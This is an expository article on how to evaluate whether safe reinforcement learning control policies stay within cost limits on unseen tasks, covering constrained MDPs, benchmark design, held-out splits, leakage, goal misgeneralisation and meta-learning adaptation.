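# Zero-shot and few-shot generalisation of learned safe control policies to unseen tasks: what counts as evidence

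## Safe reinforcement learning and the problem of new tasks

Safe reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that trains a controller (for a robot or a car, say) to pursue a goal while keeping some measured harm within a limit. Training produces a *policy*, a rule that chooses an action from what the controller observes, and sometimes from its history. Researchers often claim that such a policy stays safe on tasks that were not part of its training, either at once (*zero-shot*) or after brief experience of the new task (*few-shot*). These claims matter because real conditions rarely match training conditions exactly. They are also easy to overstate, since the field's basic theory and standard benchmarks mostly concern training conditions.

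Reinforcement learning works by trial and error. At each time step, a program called the agent receives an observation, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. One run from start to reset is an *episode*, and the sum of its rewards is the *return*. The learning algorithm starts with a policy that acts more or less at random, runs it for many episodes (usually in a simulator), and adjusts its parameters so that actions followed by high return become more likely. Because nobody writes the final policy by hand, we can't tell just by reading it what it will do in a situation that training didn't include.

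*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei) describes a simulated robot with two independently driven wheels and a third that rolls freely. The robot must drive to a goal, and each time it arrives, a new goal appears somewhere else. Circular patches on the floor count as hazards but do not block the robot, so the shortest route can cross one. If the robot has learned this task well, is it still safe when it faces a new map, the floor becomes more slippery, or its operator tolerates less time in the hazards?

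### Reward, cost and budget

The standard model of a control problem is the Markov decision process, or MDP: a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to the next, and a reward. A *constrained MDP* adds a second number, the *cost*, which measures harm at each step, and a *cost budget* $d$, which limits the total. The problem that Ray and colleagues set is

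$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} c_t\Big] \le d,$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, $r_t$ and $c_t$ are the reward and cost at step $t$, and $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ is the average over the episodes that the policy would produce. (Some papers give later steps less weight.) A policy that satisfies the inequality is *feasible*.

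A policy counts as "safe" here if its average cost stays within a set limit, so some unsafe behaviour is allowed. In the experiments of Ray and colleagues, the cost is 1 at any step with an unsafe interaction and 0 otherwise. Each episode lasts 1,000 steps and the limit is an average cost of 25 per episode, so a robot can meet it even if 2.5% of its steps are unsafe. A robot also meets the limit if it has no unsafe steps in half its episodes and 50 in each of the others.

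Ray and colleagues argue against subtracting the cost from the reward, because the designer would have to guess the size of the penalty and could not check before training which penalty yields the desired level of safety. Too small a penalty produces unsafe behaviour, and too large a one may leave the agent unable to learn anything. With a budget, the designer specifies the requirement directly and leaves the algorithm to find the trade-off between reward and cost.

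Two families of algorithms recur in what follows. *Lagrangian methods* subtract a penalty from the reward and adjust its weight during training, raising it while the average cost exceeds the budget and lowering it when the cost falls below. *Constrained policy optimisation* solves an optimisation problem at every update to find the policy near the current one that most improves the return and should keep the cost within the budget.

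Both rely on approximations, and neither guarantees a feasible policy even on the training task. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a successor to the original benchmark, reports results for the wheeled robot with goals and hazards. An algorithm that ignored cost reached an average return of 32.57 with a cost of 58.91 per episode. Constrained policy optimisation reached a return of 26.23 with a cost of 40.71, well above the limit of 25. RCPO, a Lagrangian method, met the limit with a cost of 21.45, but its return was only 18.49. In these results, lower cost came with lower return, and one of the constrained algorithms exceeded the limit even though the task had not changed.

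### A collection of tasks

A single constrained MDP describes one problem, and a policy that solves it has not necessarily generalised to any other. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) start from this point in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Much of the field had evaluated policies in the same environment they were trained in, a practice that supervised learning researchers would not accept, since their models must predict labels for data they have not seen. A claim about generalisation requires a collection of tasks, with a difference between those used for training and those used for testing.

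Their formal tool is the *contextual MDP*, a family of MDPs indexed by a variable called the context. *The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer, 2023) uses a simple version in which the context is drawn at random at the start of an episode and stays the same until the end, so each context amounts to one task. The context can determine the starting state, the dynamics, the reward and what the agent observes. Kirk and colleagues illustrate the idea with Procgen, a set of video games with computer-generated levels, where the context is the number used to generate a level. The standard protocol trains agents on 200 levels and tests them on the full range.

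For the wheeled robot, a new map changes the starting state and a slippery floor changes the dynamics. A tighter budget, say 10 instead of 25, changes only the standard that the robot's behaviour has to meet. Kirk and colleagues' definition includes a reward but no cost, so to cover this third case, the cost function and the budget must also depend on the context.

Whether the policy observes the context also matters. The robot's sensors can detect nearby hazards, while the friction of the floor may be apparent only from how the robot moves. The policy receives a new budget only if someone supplies it as an input.

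The literature uses "CMDP" for both constrained MDPs (Ji and colleagues) and contextual MDPs (Kirk and colleagues). Work on safe generalisation needs both ideas at once, so a reader who sees the abbreviation may not be able to tell whether an experiment has a cost limit, several tasks, or both. Writing out the full names avoids this ambiguity.

The *generalisation gap* is a policy's average return on the training tasks minus its average return on the test tasks. Kirk and colleagues recommend it only as a supplement to test performance, because a policy that acts at random is likely to have a gap of zero. Cost has a similar problem, because a robot that starts outside the hazards and never moves has zero cost on every static map and so generalises perfectly by that measure.

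### Why safety in training need not carry over

Write $J_c(\pi, z)$ for the average cost per episode of policy $\pi$ on task $z$. When training succeeds over a range of tasks, what the usual algorithms establish, at best, is

$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_{\text{train}}}\big[J_c(\pi, z)\big] \le d,$$

where $p_{\text{train}}$ is the probability distribution from which the training tasks came. Replace it with another distribution and the inequality no longer follows. It is weak even for individual training tasks. If the robot trains on ten equally likely maps and averages a cost of 10 on nine of them and 150 on the tenth, its overall average is 24, and it counts as feasible. Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, make the general point that guarantees of this kind depend on the distribution, and they found policies for diabetes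 management that met their constraints in training and often violated safety requirements on unseen patients.

A good return on a new task does not show that the policy is safe there. The RCPO policy above has a return of 18.49 and a cost of 21.45. If the budget drops to 10 and the policy has no input for the budget, it behaves as before and earns the same return, but its cost is now more than twice the limit. The slippery floor can have a similar effect. The robot may still reach its goals at nearly the old rate, but it brakes as late as it did on the dry floor and slides over the edges of hazards. Where hazards lie on the fastest routes, maximising return under a budget favours policies that use most of the budget, and a small change in the floor can then push the cost over the limit.

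Ray and colleagues suggest that constraints may transfer between tasks better than rewards, since a rule against striking people applies whatever a robot is building. This seems right about the rule itself, but a policy that follows it in one task may not follow it in another, because the actions that avoid a collision depend on the floor, the map and the robot.

Evidence that agents can fail to avoid danger on new maps dates from the same time as the standard benchmarks. In *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019) trained agents on five-by-five grid maps, each with one goal and one cell of lava. They tested each agent for a single episode on maps it had never seen, with no further learning. They recorded separately how often the agent reached the goal and how often it hit the lava, and treated running out of time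 as an acceptable failure. Agents that performed perfectly on their training maps still hit the lava on some new ones, and for the basic algorithm this remained true with 1,000 training maps. Lava earns a reward of −1 rather than counting against a cost budget, so the experiment does not test constrained algorithms. The failure is more striking because the new maps came from the same distribution as the training maps, with the same physics and the same effect of lava.

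The same experiment includes an early example of a *shield*, a component that checks the policy's proposed actions at run time and blocks or discourages those it predicts to be unsafe. Kenton and colleagues trained a classifier on state-action pairs labelled by whether a catastrophe had followed. At test time, if the classifier flagged the agent's preferred action, the agent moved to its next choice, and the episode ended if no acceptable action remained. The shield reduced catastrophes compared with the basic algorithm, but with more than 100 training maps it also reduced the share of maps solved, probably because the classifier raised too many false alarms.

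A blocker of this sort acts only at the last moment, which is too late when the dangerous choice came several steps earlier. Later shields predict further ahead. Kwon and colleagues' shield forecasts a patient's blood glucose for each candidate action and lowers the probability of actions with dangerous forecasts. In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025), a related device, a filter on actions, reduced or eliminated violations during training while matching or beating the task performance of standard constrained algorithms. That result covers only training, and a shield may still fail on a new task. For example, a shield that predicts braking distance from data on a dry floor may approve manoeuvres that fail on a wet one.

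### What the standard benchmarks test

Safe reinforcement learning benchmarks do not, by default, measure how well safety carries over to new tasks. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) introduced a suite for measuring progress towards agents that respect safety constraints while training. Its 18 constrained environments combine three robots, three kinds of goal and two densities of hazards. Ray and colleagues proposed measuring the final policy's return, its cost, and the average cost over the whole of training.

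Ray and colleagues wanted agents to generalise, so they randomised the layout at the start of every episode to prevent agents from memorising a route. The wheeled robot trained for 10 million steps, or 10,000 episodes of 1,000 steps, and so met about 10,000 layouts. Any further episode almost certainly has a layout the robot has not seen, so the benchmark does test new maps in this limited sense. But training and test layouts come from the same source, and there is no fixed training set to compare against, so the default scores do not measure a generalisation gap. They also do not measure performance on slippery floors or under tighter budgets. Ray and colleagues acknowledge that they did not divide the layouts into training and test sets, though their software allows it, and they leave safe transfer to future work. They propose, for example, training an agent on a sparse level and then moving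 it to a denser one.

Ji and colleagues extended the suite, testing 16 algorithms across 54 environments. By default, they evaluate each policy over 10 runs at a budget of 25, with several *seeds* (independent repetitions of training with different random numbers), and their protocol describes no held-out tasks. Each result for the sparse and dense versions of the robot's task comes from training on that version, so these results don't test transfer. In *CRAX*, a faster benchmark with eight tasks at three levels of difficulty, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) evaluate each final policy over 128 episodes and call it safe if its average cost stays below 25. One Lagrangian method was safe in 96% of the combinations of task and level, which is impressive constraint satisfaction, but it had trained on those combinations. The paper reports transfer results only in an appendix.

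*Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) describes many benchmark studies as comparing only the return and the cost of the final policy. Some suites support further tests. For example, *safe-control-gym* (Yuan, Hall and colleagues, 2021) can disturb a robot's inertial properties in a repeatable way. But researchers generally have to design the split between training and test tasks themselves, as in *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025), whose experiments used modified navigation tasks and reserved some target speeds for testing. A good score on Safety-Gymnasium is therefore not, by itself, evidence of safety on unseen tasks, and two papers that both use it may have tested quite different things.

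A claim about safe generalisation therefore needs to specify the policy, how the tasks were drawn, how much contact the policy had with them, the safety criterion, and how often the policy met it. A benchmark name and an average cost are not enough. A complete claim about the wheeled robot, with invented numbers, would be that a policy trained on 200 maps with a dry floor kept its cost at or below 25 in 93% of episodes when run once, without adaptation, on each of 500 new maps from the same generator with 30% lower friction.

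## Choosing the tasks that are held out

The choice of held-out tasks limits what any result can show. In the invented claim about the wheeled robot, the held-out tasks differ from the training tasks in two ways. The 500 maps are new but come from the same generator as the training maps. The 30% lower friction is new in a stronger sense, because the robot trained only on a dry floor. A robot could cope with one change and fail at the other, and a single score for both would not show which.

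### What can change

| What changes | Example for the wheeled robot | What success would show |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Targets appear in a corner that training never used | The policy can combine hazard avoidance with a new destination |
| Layout | Hazards lie in new places | The policy responds to hazards it detects and has not just memorised routes |
| Dynamics | The floor has less grip | The policy leaves enough margin, or adjusts to how the robot moves |
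| Cost function | Contact with vases now counts as harm | The policy can take in a new definition of harm |
| Budget | The limit falls from 25 to 10 | The policy can give up return for lower cost on request |
| Instruction | An operator types "keep off the blue patches" | The policy can turn words into a limit on its behaviour |

A new cost function or budget makes a fair zero-shot test only if the policy receives some signal of the change. Kirk and colleagues make the same point about rewards, noting that when the goal varies, the policy often needs some indication of it, or no single policy can solve every task. If vases become hazards and the robot isn't told, for example, a low cost means only that few vases were in its way or that it avoids all objects.

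Rearranging objects or changing their appearance takes less work than building a simulator with adjustable physics. Of the 55 environments that Kirk and colleagues catalogued, 42 vary the starting state (which includes the layout), 29 vary what the agent observes, 20 vary the reward and 19 vary the dynamics. Results on new layouts are the easiest to collect, but they are weak evidence of how a policy would handle new physics.

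### Kinds of split

Many environments generate each level from a single number and give the researcher no other control, so the only real choice is how many levels to train on. Researchers could train on one level and test on the full range, though Kirk and colleagues found no examples of this. They could train on a small set, such as Procgen's 200 levels, which the policy may overfit. Or they could train on everything except a few reserved levels, which tests for little beyond memorisation. Kirk and colleagues still think reserving levels should be the default throughout reinforcement learning. Safety Gym's fresh layouts come close to this design.

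Other environments let researchers set factors such as friction directly, which allows more kinds of test. *Inferring Behavior-Specific Context Improves Zero-Shot Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ndir, Biedenkapp and Awad, 2024) gives the basic definitions. The test contexts must not appear in training, although the training and test ranges may overlap. A test measures *interpolation* if all its values fall within the limits of the training values, and *extrapolation* if they all fall outside. With several factors, a test can interpolate along one and extrapolate along another.

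Kirk and colleagues add a case in between. Suppose that in training either friction varies from 0.5 to 1 while gravity stays at 1, or gravity varies from 0.5 to 1 while friction stays at 1. A test with friction at 0.7 and gravity at 1 is interpolation. With both at 0.5, each value is familiar but the combination is new, and Kirk and colleagues call this *combinatorial interpolation*. With friction at 0.2, the test is extrapolation. (They also describe the new combinations as those inside the convex hull of the training values, the smallest region without dents that contains them. That condition is stricter: the hull here is a triangle, and the point with both values at 0.5 lies outside it.)

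New combinations of familiar conditions matter for safety because risks can compound. A robot may have driven on slippery floors with few hazards and on dry floors with many, but never on a slippery floor with many hazards, where a slide is most likely to end in a hazard.

Kirk and colleagues offer a rough ordering of these tests by difficulty:

1. Interpolation along a factor with a natural order, such as friction, is probably the easiest.
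2. Next come unseen combinations that involve a factor with no natural order, such as the type of robot.
3. Extrapolation along an ordered factor is harder.
4. An entirely new value of an unordered factor is the hardest.

A test also gets harder as more factors take values outside their training range, and easier as training covers more contexts or a wider range of the factor in question. More training steps on the same contexts help only up to a point. Kirk and colleagues see no reason to expect standard reinforcement learning to succeed when a test involves extrapolation. They think success will require prior knowledge built into the method, or adaptation during the test.

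This ordering was designed for return, but for safety the direction of extrapolation matters too. If training covered friction between 0.5 and 1, then 1.1 and 0.2 both count as extrapolation, but the robot brakes better at 1.1 and slides at 0.2. A paper that pools results from both directions can report successful extrapolation because of the safer, high-friction tasks.

Changing an ordered factor can also change another factor. *Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control* (2026) trained with three agents, using three obstacles in two-dimensional environments and six in three-dimensional ones, then tested with more agents and more obstacles on a map of the same size. The proposed method stayed safe as the number of agents grew, while the competing methods did not. This is extrapolation in a direction that makes the task more dangerous. But adding agents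 to the same map also increased crowding, and the test can't separate the two effects. Testing more agents on a larger map, at the same density, would have helped.

Road layouts have no natural order, so a new type of road belongs at the hard end of the list. *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a safety layer for simulated driving, with a motorway merge as the main benchmark and a highway, an intersection and a racetrack as the held-out layouts. The safety layer reduced collisions on all three, by varying amounts. The paper presents this as a stress test rather than a claim of universal transfer, which seems right because three layouts can't represent roads in general.

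Kirk and colleagues prefer controllable factors to purely random generation because, when one number determines everything about a level, researchers cannot measure generalisation along a particular factor without labelling the levels or taking the generator apart. Researchers also cannot easily check that a supposedly new combination of factors is new. Kirk and colleagues recommend a mixture, in which the researcher sets the factors under study and a generator fills in the rest. For the wheeled robot, that would mean fixing the friction and the number of hazards and letting the generator choose where the hazards go.

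### Unseen squares on a chessboard

A test may require little generalisation even if none of its tasks appeared in training. Much research on *in-context adaptation*, where a policy uses its recorded history to change its behaviour while its parameters stay fixed, uses a "dark room", a grid with a hidden goal. Researchers place goals at random and reserve some positions for the test. In *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Moeini, Kwon and colleagues object that this may test only interpolation. Suppose the training goals appear only on the black squares of a chessboard and the test goals only on the white ones. Every test goal is unseen, but each white square is next to black squares, so a policy that can reach those may reach the white square by blending routes it already knows.

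The argument is convincing for goals but weaker for hazards. A small shift in a goal changes the best route slightly, whereas a small shift in a hazard can put it directly on a route that used to pass beside it. Kenton and colleagues' agents hit lava on new maps from the same distribution as their training maps, so interpolation alone can expose unsafe behaviour. Failure at interpolation is therefore informative, but success supports only a modest claim.

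Moeini and colleagues built five benchmarks with this distinction in mind. In SafeDarkRoom, the agent moves on a nine-by-nine grid with a hidden goal and obstacles (25 in their example), and it perceives only its own position. Each step onto an obstacle incurs a cost of 1. Reaching the goal gives the only reward and ends the episode. The agent gets 50 episodes of at most 30 steps on each map, so it has to find the obstacles by hitting them and then remember where they were. Two SafeDarkMujoco benchmarks pose the same problem in a physics simulator, with robots called Point and Car that have no range sensors. The two SafeVelocity benchmarks use simulated walking robots, HalfCheetah and Ant, whose target velocity differs from task to task.

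For SafeVelocity, Moeini and colleagues held out some velocity multipliers from a range of 0.5 to 1.0 in steps of 0.05. They class these tasks as unseen but within the training distribution, and as easier than the others. This is fair, because with steps this small a held-out value will usually have a training value close by. SafeVelocity is therefore roughly a one-dimensional version of the chessboard.

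The other three benchmarks use a centre-to-edge split. The agent starts in the middle of the map. In training, obstacles and goals tend to lie near the middle, and at test they tend to lie near the edges. If $d(x)$ is the distance of cell $x$ from the centre, the probability of an obstacle at $x$ follows

$$P_{\text{train}}(x) \propto e^{-\alpha d(x)}, \qquad P_{\text{test}}(x) \propto e^{\alpha d(x)},$$

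and goals follow a similar pattern. The number $\alpha$ sets how strongly each distribution favours its own region.

Moeini and colleagues describe the shift as demonstrably out of distribution. They support this with a proposition that the total variation distance between the training and test distributions approaches 1 as $\alpha$ grows without limit. This distance is half the sum, over all cells, of the absolute difference between the two probabilities. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if no cell is possible under both. The proposition is correct, but at any finite $\alpha$ every cell can hold an obstacle in both training and test, so the strength of the shift depends on the value of $\alpha$ used in the experiments.

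A toy case shows how much. Take one obstacle and five cells, at distances 0 to 4 from the centre.

| Distance from centre | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training, $\alpha = 0.5$ | 0.429 | 0.260 | 0.158 | 0.096 | 0.058 |
| Test, $\alpha = 0.5$ | 0.058 | 0.096 | 0.158 | 0.260 | 0.429 |
| Training, $\alpha = 2$ | 0.865 | 0.117 | 0.016 | 0.002 | 0.0003 |
| Test, $\alpha = 2$ | 0.0003 | 0.002 | 0.016 | 0.117 | 0.865 |

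The total variation distance is about 0.535 at $\alpha = 0.5$, the value Moeini and colleagues used, and about 0.98 at $\alpha = 2$. On the full nine-by-nine grid, the same calculation for a single object gives about 0.49, so the distributions overlap by roughly half.

At $\alpha = 0.5$, the overlap puts the goal in each corner cell in about one training task in 300. Moeini and colleagues trained their method on SafeDarkRoom for about a million steps, with at most 1,500 steps per map. That is more than 650 maps, so the goal would have been in each corner about twice. On these numbers, the test goals also occur in training, though rarely, and the split changes how often each goal position occurs more than which positions occur.

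The main text defines $d$ as Euclidean distance, but the proof of the proposition uses squared distance. With squared distance, the toy case at $\alpha = 0.5$ gives about 0.99, and on the full grid about 94% of test goals would lie in the corners, against fewer than one in ten million training goals. The same $\alpha$ can therefore describe a moderate shift or a nearly complete one, depending on the definition, so anyone who relies on these benchmarks should check which one the released code uses.

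Even under the milder reading, whole maps differ more between training and test than single objects do. A map with most of its 25 obstacles near the edge would be very unusual in training, although each obstacle on its own would not. The split makes the task harder by moving the goal farther away, but easier by leaving fewer obstacles near the start. The budgets add no extrapolation in SafeDarkRoom, where the test range of 1 to 10 lies within the training range of 1 to 15. The centre-to-edge split is a harder test than the chessboard, but the proposition does not establish how much harder.

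### Rules and the cues that accompany them

A held-out task can differ greatly from the training tasks and still fail to show whether a policy generalises. A policy can behave well in training by following a cue that happened to accompany the right behaviour, and a held-out task that preserves the cue will not expose this.

The standard example comes from CoinRun, a Procgen game in which an agent dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, then moved it to random places. The agents still crossed the levels competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralisation*, meaning that the agent keeps its abilities in the new environment but pursues a goal its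 designers didn't intend. Testing on new levels with the coin still at the end would not have revealed the problem, however many levels were used, because an agent trying to reach the coin and an agent trying to go right behave the same way there.

A little variety in training can help a lot, though the amount needed differs between tasks. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of training levels, the agents went for it much more reliably. In a replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for the agent to handle coins anywhere. But in a maze where the goal was a piece of cheese in the upper right corner, Langosco and colleagues' agents kept using location as a cue until the cheese could appear in quite a large region.

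*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) turns this into a definition useful for test design. A level is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal ("go to the corner") is also optimal for the true goal ("go to the cheese"). In a *distinguishing* level, some policy can do well by the proxy and badly by the true goal. In two of the paper's environments, agents given ordinary training on randomly generated levels kept following the proxy until about 10% of levels were distinguishing. In a third, the threshold was about 1%. When distinguishing levels are rare, a policy that gets them all wrong loses very little average return.

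An average cost budget has the same weakness. If hazards block the direct route on only 2% of the robot's training maps, a policy that always takes the direct route can stay within the budget without learning to go around hazards. Its average cost would be about the same on held-out maps from the same generator, which would seem to confirm that the policy is safe.

Researchers can therefore take a policy trained without any cost and run it on the held-out tasks. If it also stays within the budget, those tasks do not test safety, even though they may be good enough for testing competence. Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, trained neural networks to imitate either a safe or an unsafe teacher in simulated quadcopter navigation. The two teachers were about equally easy to imitate on the training tasks, but the safe one was considerably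 harder to imitate on new tasks. They argue that safe behaviour depends on the details of the task in a more complicated way than merely competent behaviour does, so a network has more to learn before it can handle a new task.

Misleading cues also cause physical accidents. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a real robot that had to take a book from a shelf, pulling it horizontally if nothing was stacked on top and vertically if something was. Both cases were equally common in the training demonstrations, but a white background usually accompanied the horizontal pull. In tests with a white background, the robot often pulled horizontally even when another book was on top, and that book fell. The robot succeeded in 44% of trials, and in 84% after the researchers identified the demonstrations responsible and rebalanced the data. It learned by imitation and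 had no cost budget, so this is not a test of constrained reinforcement learning, but a safety claim needs held-out cases of this kind, where the action associated with the cue in training is unsafe.

It is hard to predict which cue a policy will pick up. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It usually chose the gem, following colour over shape. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find objects in mazes, tested them on 276 pairs of objects, and found that shape tended to matter more than colour. They also found that preferences from a first stage of training persisted after a second stage with a different goal, so the latest training tasks may not be the only source of misleading cues. A careful test therefore varies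 each plausible cue separately. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (2025) provides a good example. In its training data, the camera angle is correlated with the position of an object, and its test cases break the correlation.

A policy can even create its own cues. *Bad Habits* (2023) describes agents that come to rely on regularities that hold only because the agents always take the same route. If something forces an agent off that route, the regularities disappear and its actions can be wrong. A slippery floor could force the wheeled robot off its route without changing the map.

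The centre-to-edge split is a better test of generalisation than the overlap between its training and test tasks might suggest. In training, obstacles cluster near the start, so a policy could avoid most of them by leaving the middle quickly and treating the edges as safe. At test, that habit would take it into the obstacles. A policy that succeeds there has to use something else, such as its memory of where it ran into obstacles.

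### Leakage

A good split loses its value if information about the test tasks reaches the policy or the people training it. This most often happens through tuning. Researchers have to choose many settings in reinforcement learning, including the learning rate, the network size and when to stop training. If they choose them by looking at the cost on the test tasks, those tasks are no longer held out, even though the policy never trained on them.

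The usual remedy is to tune on a third set of tasks. For extrapolation, researchers must decide where these tasks come from. Tuning on slippery floors gives the method information about the shift it is supposed to handle unprepared, while tuning on dry floors may favour settings that fail on slippery ones. Either choice can be reasonable, but they support different claims. Moeini and colleagues tuned the competing methods for a fair comparison, and in one of their ablations (experiments that change one part of a method) they plot return on ten random test environments during training. This would be leakage only if the plot influenced the choice of settings. A paper can remove the doubt by stating which tasks were used for tuning.

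Test maps can also repeat training maps if the two sets share seeds. A seed here is the number from which a simulator generates a map, not the seed for a repetition of training. The same seed produces the same map, so if the training and test programs both start counting from zero, the "new" maps may be ones the policy trained on. This has happened in safe control. *Seeing Before Colliding* (2026) reports held-out results on seeds 10000 to 10019 after a seed leak in MetaDrive, a driving simulator, was corrected. On the corrected test, the proposed method had catastrophic outcomes in 26% of episodes, against 41% for the baseline, so the comparison still favoured it. Readers can check whether a paper states separate seed ranges for training and testing.

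Test tasks generated from different seeds than the training tasks can still be near-duplicates of them. Weltevrede and colleagues call a test task *reachable* if the agent could have arrived at its starting state by some sequence of actions during training. They trained agents from 40 starting states in a small grid of four rooms and built two test sets of 40 tasks. The reachable set kept each training task's walls and goal and changed only the agent's position and direction. The unreachable set also changed the walls to an arrangement not used in training. More exploration during training improved results on both sets, but earlier practice from the test starting states can explain the improvement only on the reachable set.

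For the wheeled robot, the equivalent is a familiar map with a new starting point. Such tests are still useful because a new start can push the robot off its usual route and expose the failures that *Bad Habits* describes. But they are not evidence about new maps, and a paper that includes both kinds of test should report them separately. It can also report the cost on each held-out task against that task's distance from the nearest training task, so that readers can see whether safety declines as the tasks become less familiar.

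## How much contact with the new task is allowed

Suppose the wheeled robot arrives at a warehouse with a wet floor, which it never met in training. Researchers could score it from its first step, let it practise for an hour before scoring begins, or adjust it beforehand with recordings of another robot on the same floor. Each test uses a held-out task, and a paper might report any of them as safe transfer, but the robot gets very different amounts of help. Three questions separate the cases:

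- What data from the test task does the system use?
- Do its parameters change in response?
- From what moment do violations count?

| Kind of transfer | Data from the test task | Do parameters change? | When violations count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | None before the test, and no adaptation during it | No | From the first step |
| In-context | The policy's own history on the task, which grows as it acts | No | From the first step, unless researchers allow free episodes |
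| Few-shot | A small, stated amount, usually gathered by acting in the task | Usually | Often only after adaptation |
| Adaptation from logged data | Records that exist before the policy acts | Usually, though some methods change only an input | From the new policy's first step, so any harm done while gathering the records goes uncounted |

Meta-reinforcement learning, the study of how to train agents that adapt quickly, has a symbol for the moment when scoring begins. Beck, Vuorio and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, call it the *shot*, $K$. If an agent spends $H$ episodes on a task $z$, numbered from 0, and $G(\tau_k)$ is the return of episode $k$, the quantity to maximise is

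$$\mathbb{E}_{z}\Big[\sum_{k=K}^{H-1} G(\tau_k)\Big].$$

With $K = 0$, researchers score every episode, while with $K = 20$ they leave out the first 20. Beck and colleagues note that an unscored period encourages the agent to take more risks. The choice of $K$ therefore affects how the agent behaves as well as how researchers score it.

The word "shot" comes from image classification, where a five-shot learner sees five labelled pictures of each new class, which harms nobody. In *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, Grigsby, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) describe the free episodes as exploration "without consequence". These episodes don't affect the score, but a real robot can still slide into a hazard during one.

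### Adapting by changing parameters

Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, introduced a few-shot procedure, known as MAML, on which many later methods build. It looks for starting parameters $\theta$ from which a small amount of learning produces a large improvement. Training repeats five steps:

1. Draw a batch of training tasks.
2. On each task $i$, run the policy with parameters $\theta$ for $K$ episodes.
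3. Use those episodes to estimate how the average return $J_i$ changes with the parameters, and take a step uphill: $\theta_i' = \theta + \alpha \nabla_\theta J_i(\theta)$.
4. Run each adapted policy $\theta_i'$ for some new episodes on its own task.
5. Adjust the shared starting point so that the adapted policies do better: $\theta \leftarrow \theta + \beta \nabla_\theta \sum_i J_i(\theta_i')$.

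The numbers $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the step sizes. On a held-out task, researchers carry out steps 2 and 3, then score the adapted policy.

In a toy version, the policy has a single parameter, the distance from a hazard at which the robot starts to brake. The best value is 0.6 metres on a dry floor and 1.4 metres on a wet one, and the loss is the squared distance from the best value. If training uses both floors equally, MAML converges to a starting value of 1.0 metres. With $\alpha = 0.25$, one update on a wet floor raises the braking distance to 1.2 metres and a second raises it to 1.3. The danger is that the robot brakes 0.4 metres too late while it gathers its first batch of data, and still brakes 0.1 metres too late after two updates.

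Step 5 does not penalise this, because it sums only the adapted policies' returns. Subtracting a cost penalty from those returns makes the adapted policies safer but still leaves the episodes in step 2 unscored.

A policy can also train on more than $K$ episodes of the new task. Finn and colleagues explain that each further update needs new episodes from the current policy, because their gradient estimator doesn't work with old ones. A paper should therefore report the total number of episodes, which is 60 for three updates with $K = 20$.

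### Adapting through memory

In-context adaptation adjusts a policy's behaviour to a new task without changing its parameters. Beck and colleagues describe an early method, RL², which trains a recurrent network, meaning one with an internal memory. The training program draws a task, clears the memory and runs several episodes in a row, keeping the memory between episodes. At each step, the network receives the current state, its previous action and the reward that followed, updates its memory and chooses an action. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the network's parameters to raise the total return over all the episodes, with no initial exploration period left out of the total.

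On a held-out task, the parameters stay frozen and only the memory changes. Many recent systems keep a full record of what happened instead of a compressed memory. In *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, the record includes the cost of each step, and the policy also receives as input how much more cost it may incur in the current episode. Without the costs, the policy might be unable to tell which of its past actions were harmful.

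A policy with memory can react sooner than one that uses MAML, which changes only after a whole batch of episodes. If the robot slides past its braking point, a policy that remembers the slide and has trained on many floors can brake earlier at the next hazard. However, Beck and colleagues note that gradient updates can, under certain conditions, learn even a task outside the training distribution, whereas RL² may generalise poorly there. On a floor more slippery than any in training, the quick reaction of a policy with memory may therefore be wrong.

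### Borderline cases

Suppose a policy was trained with friction as an input, and an operator enters the friction of the wet floor. Beck and colleagues treat generalisation from a given task description as zero-shot, since the policy uses no data from the task. That seems right, but the label should be "zero-shot with the context given", because the result applies only where someone can supply the context. The description also has to relate new tasks to old ones. A policy trained at a friction of 0.5 can interpret 0.4 relative to that value, but the code "floor type 7" is useless to it if training covered only types 1 to 6. The test is zero-shot if the friction value comes from a data sheet, but if engineers obtained it by driving a robot around the warehouse, the system has adapted from logged data.

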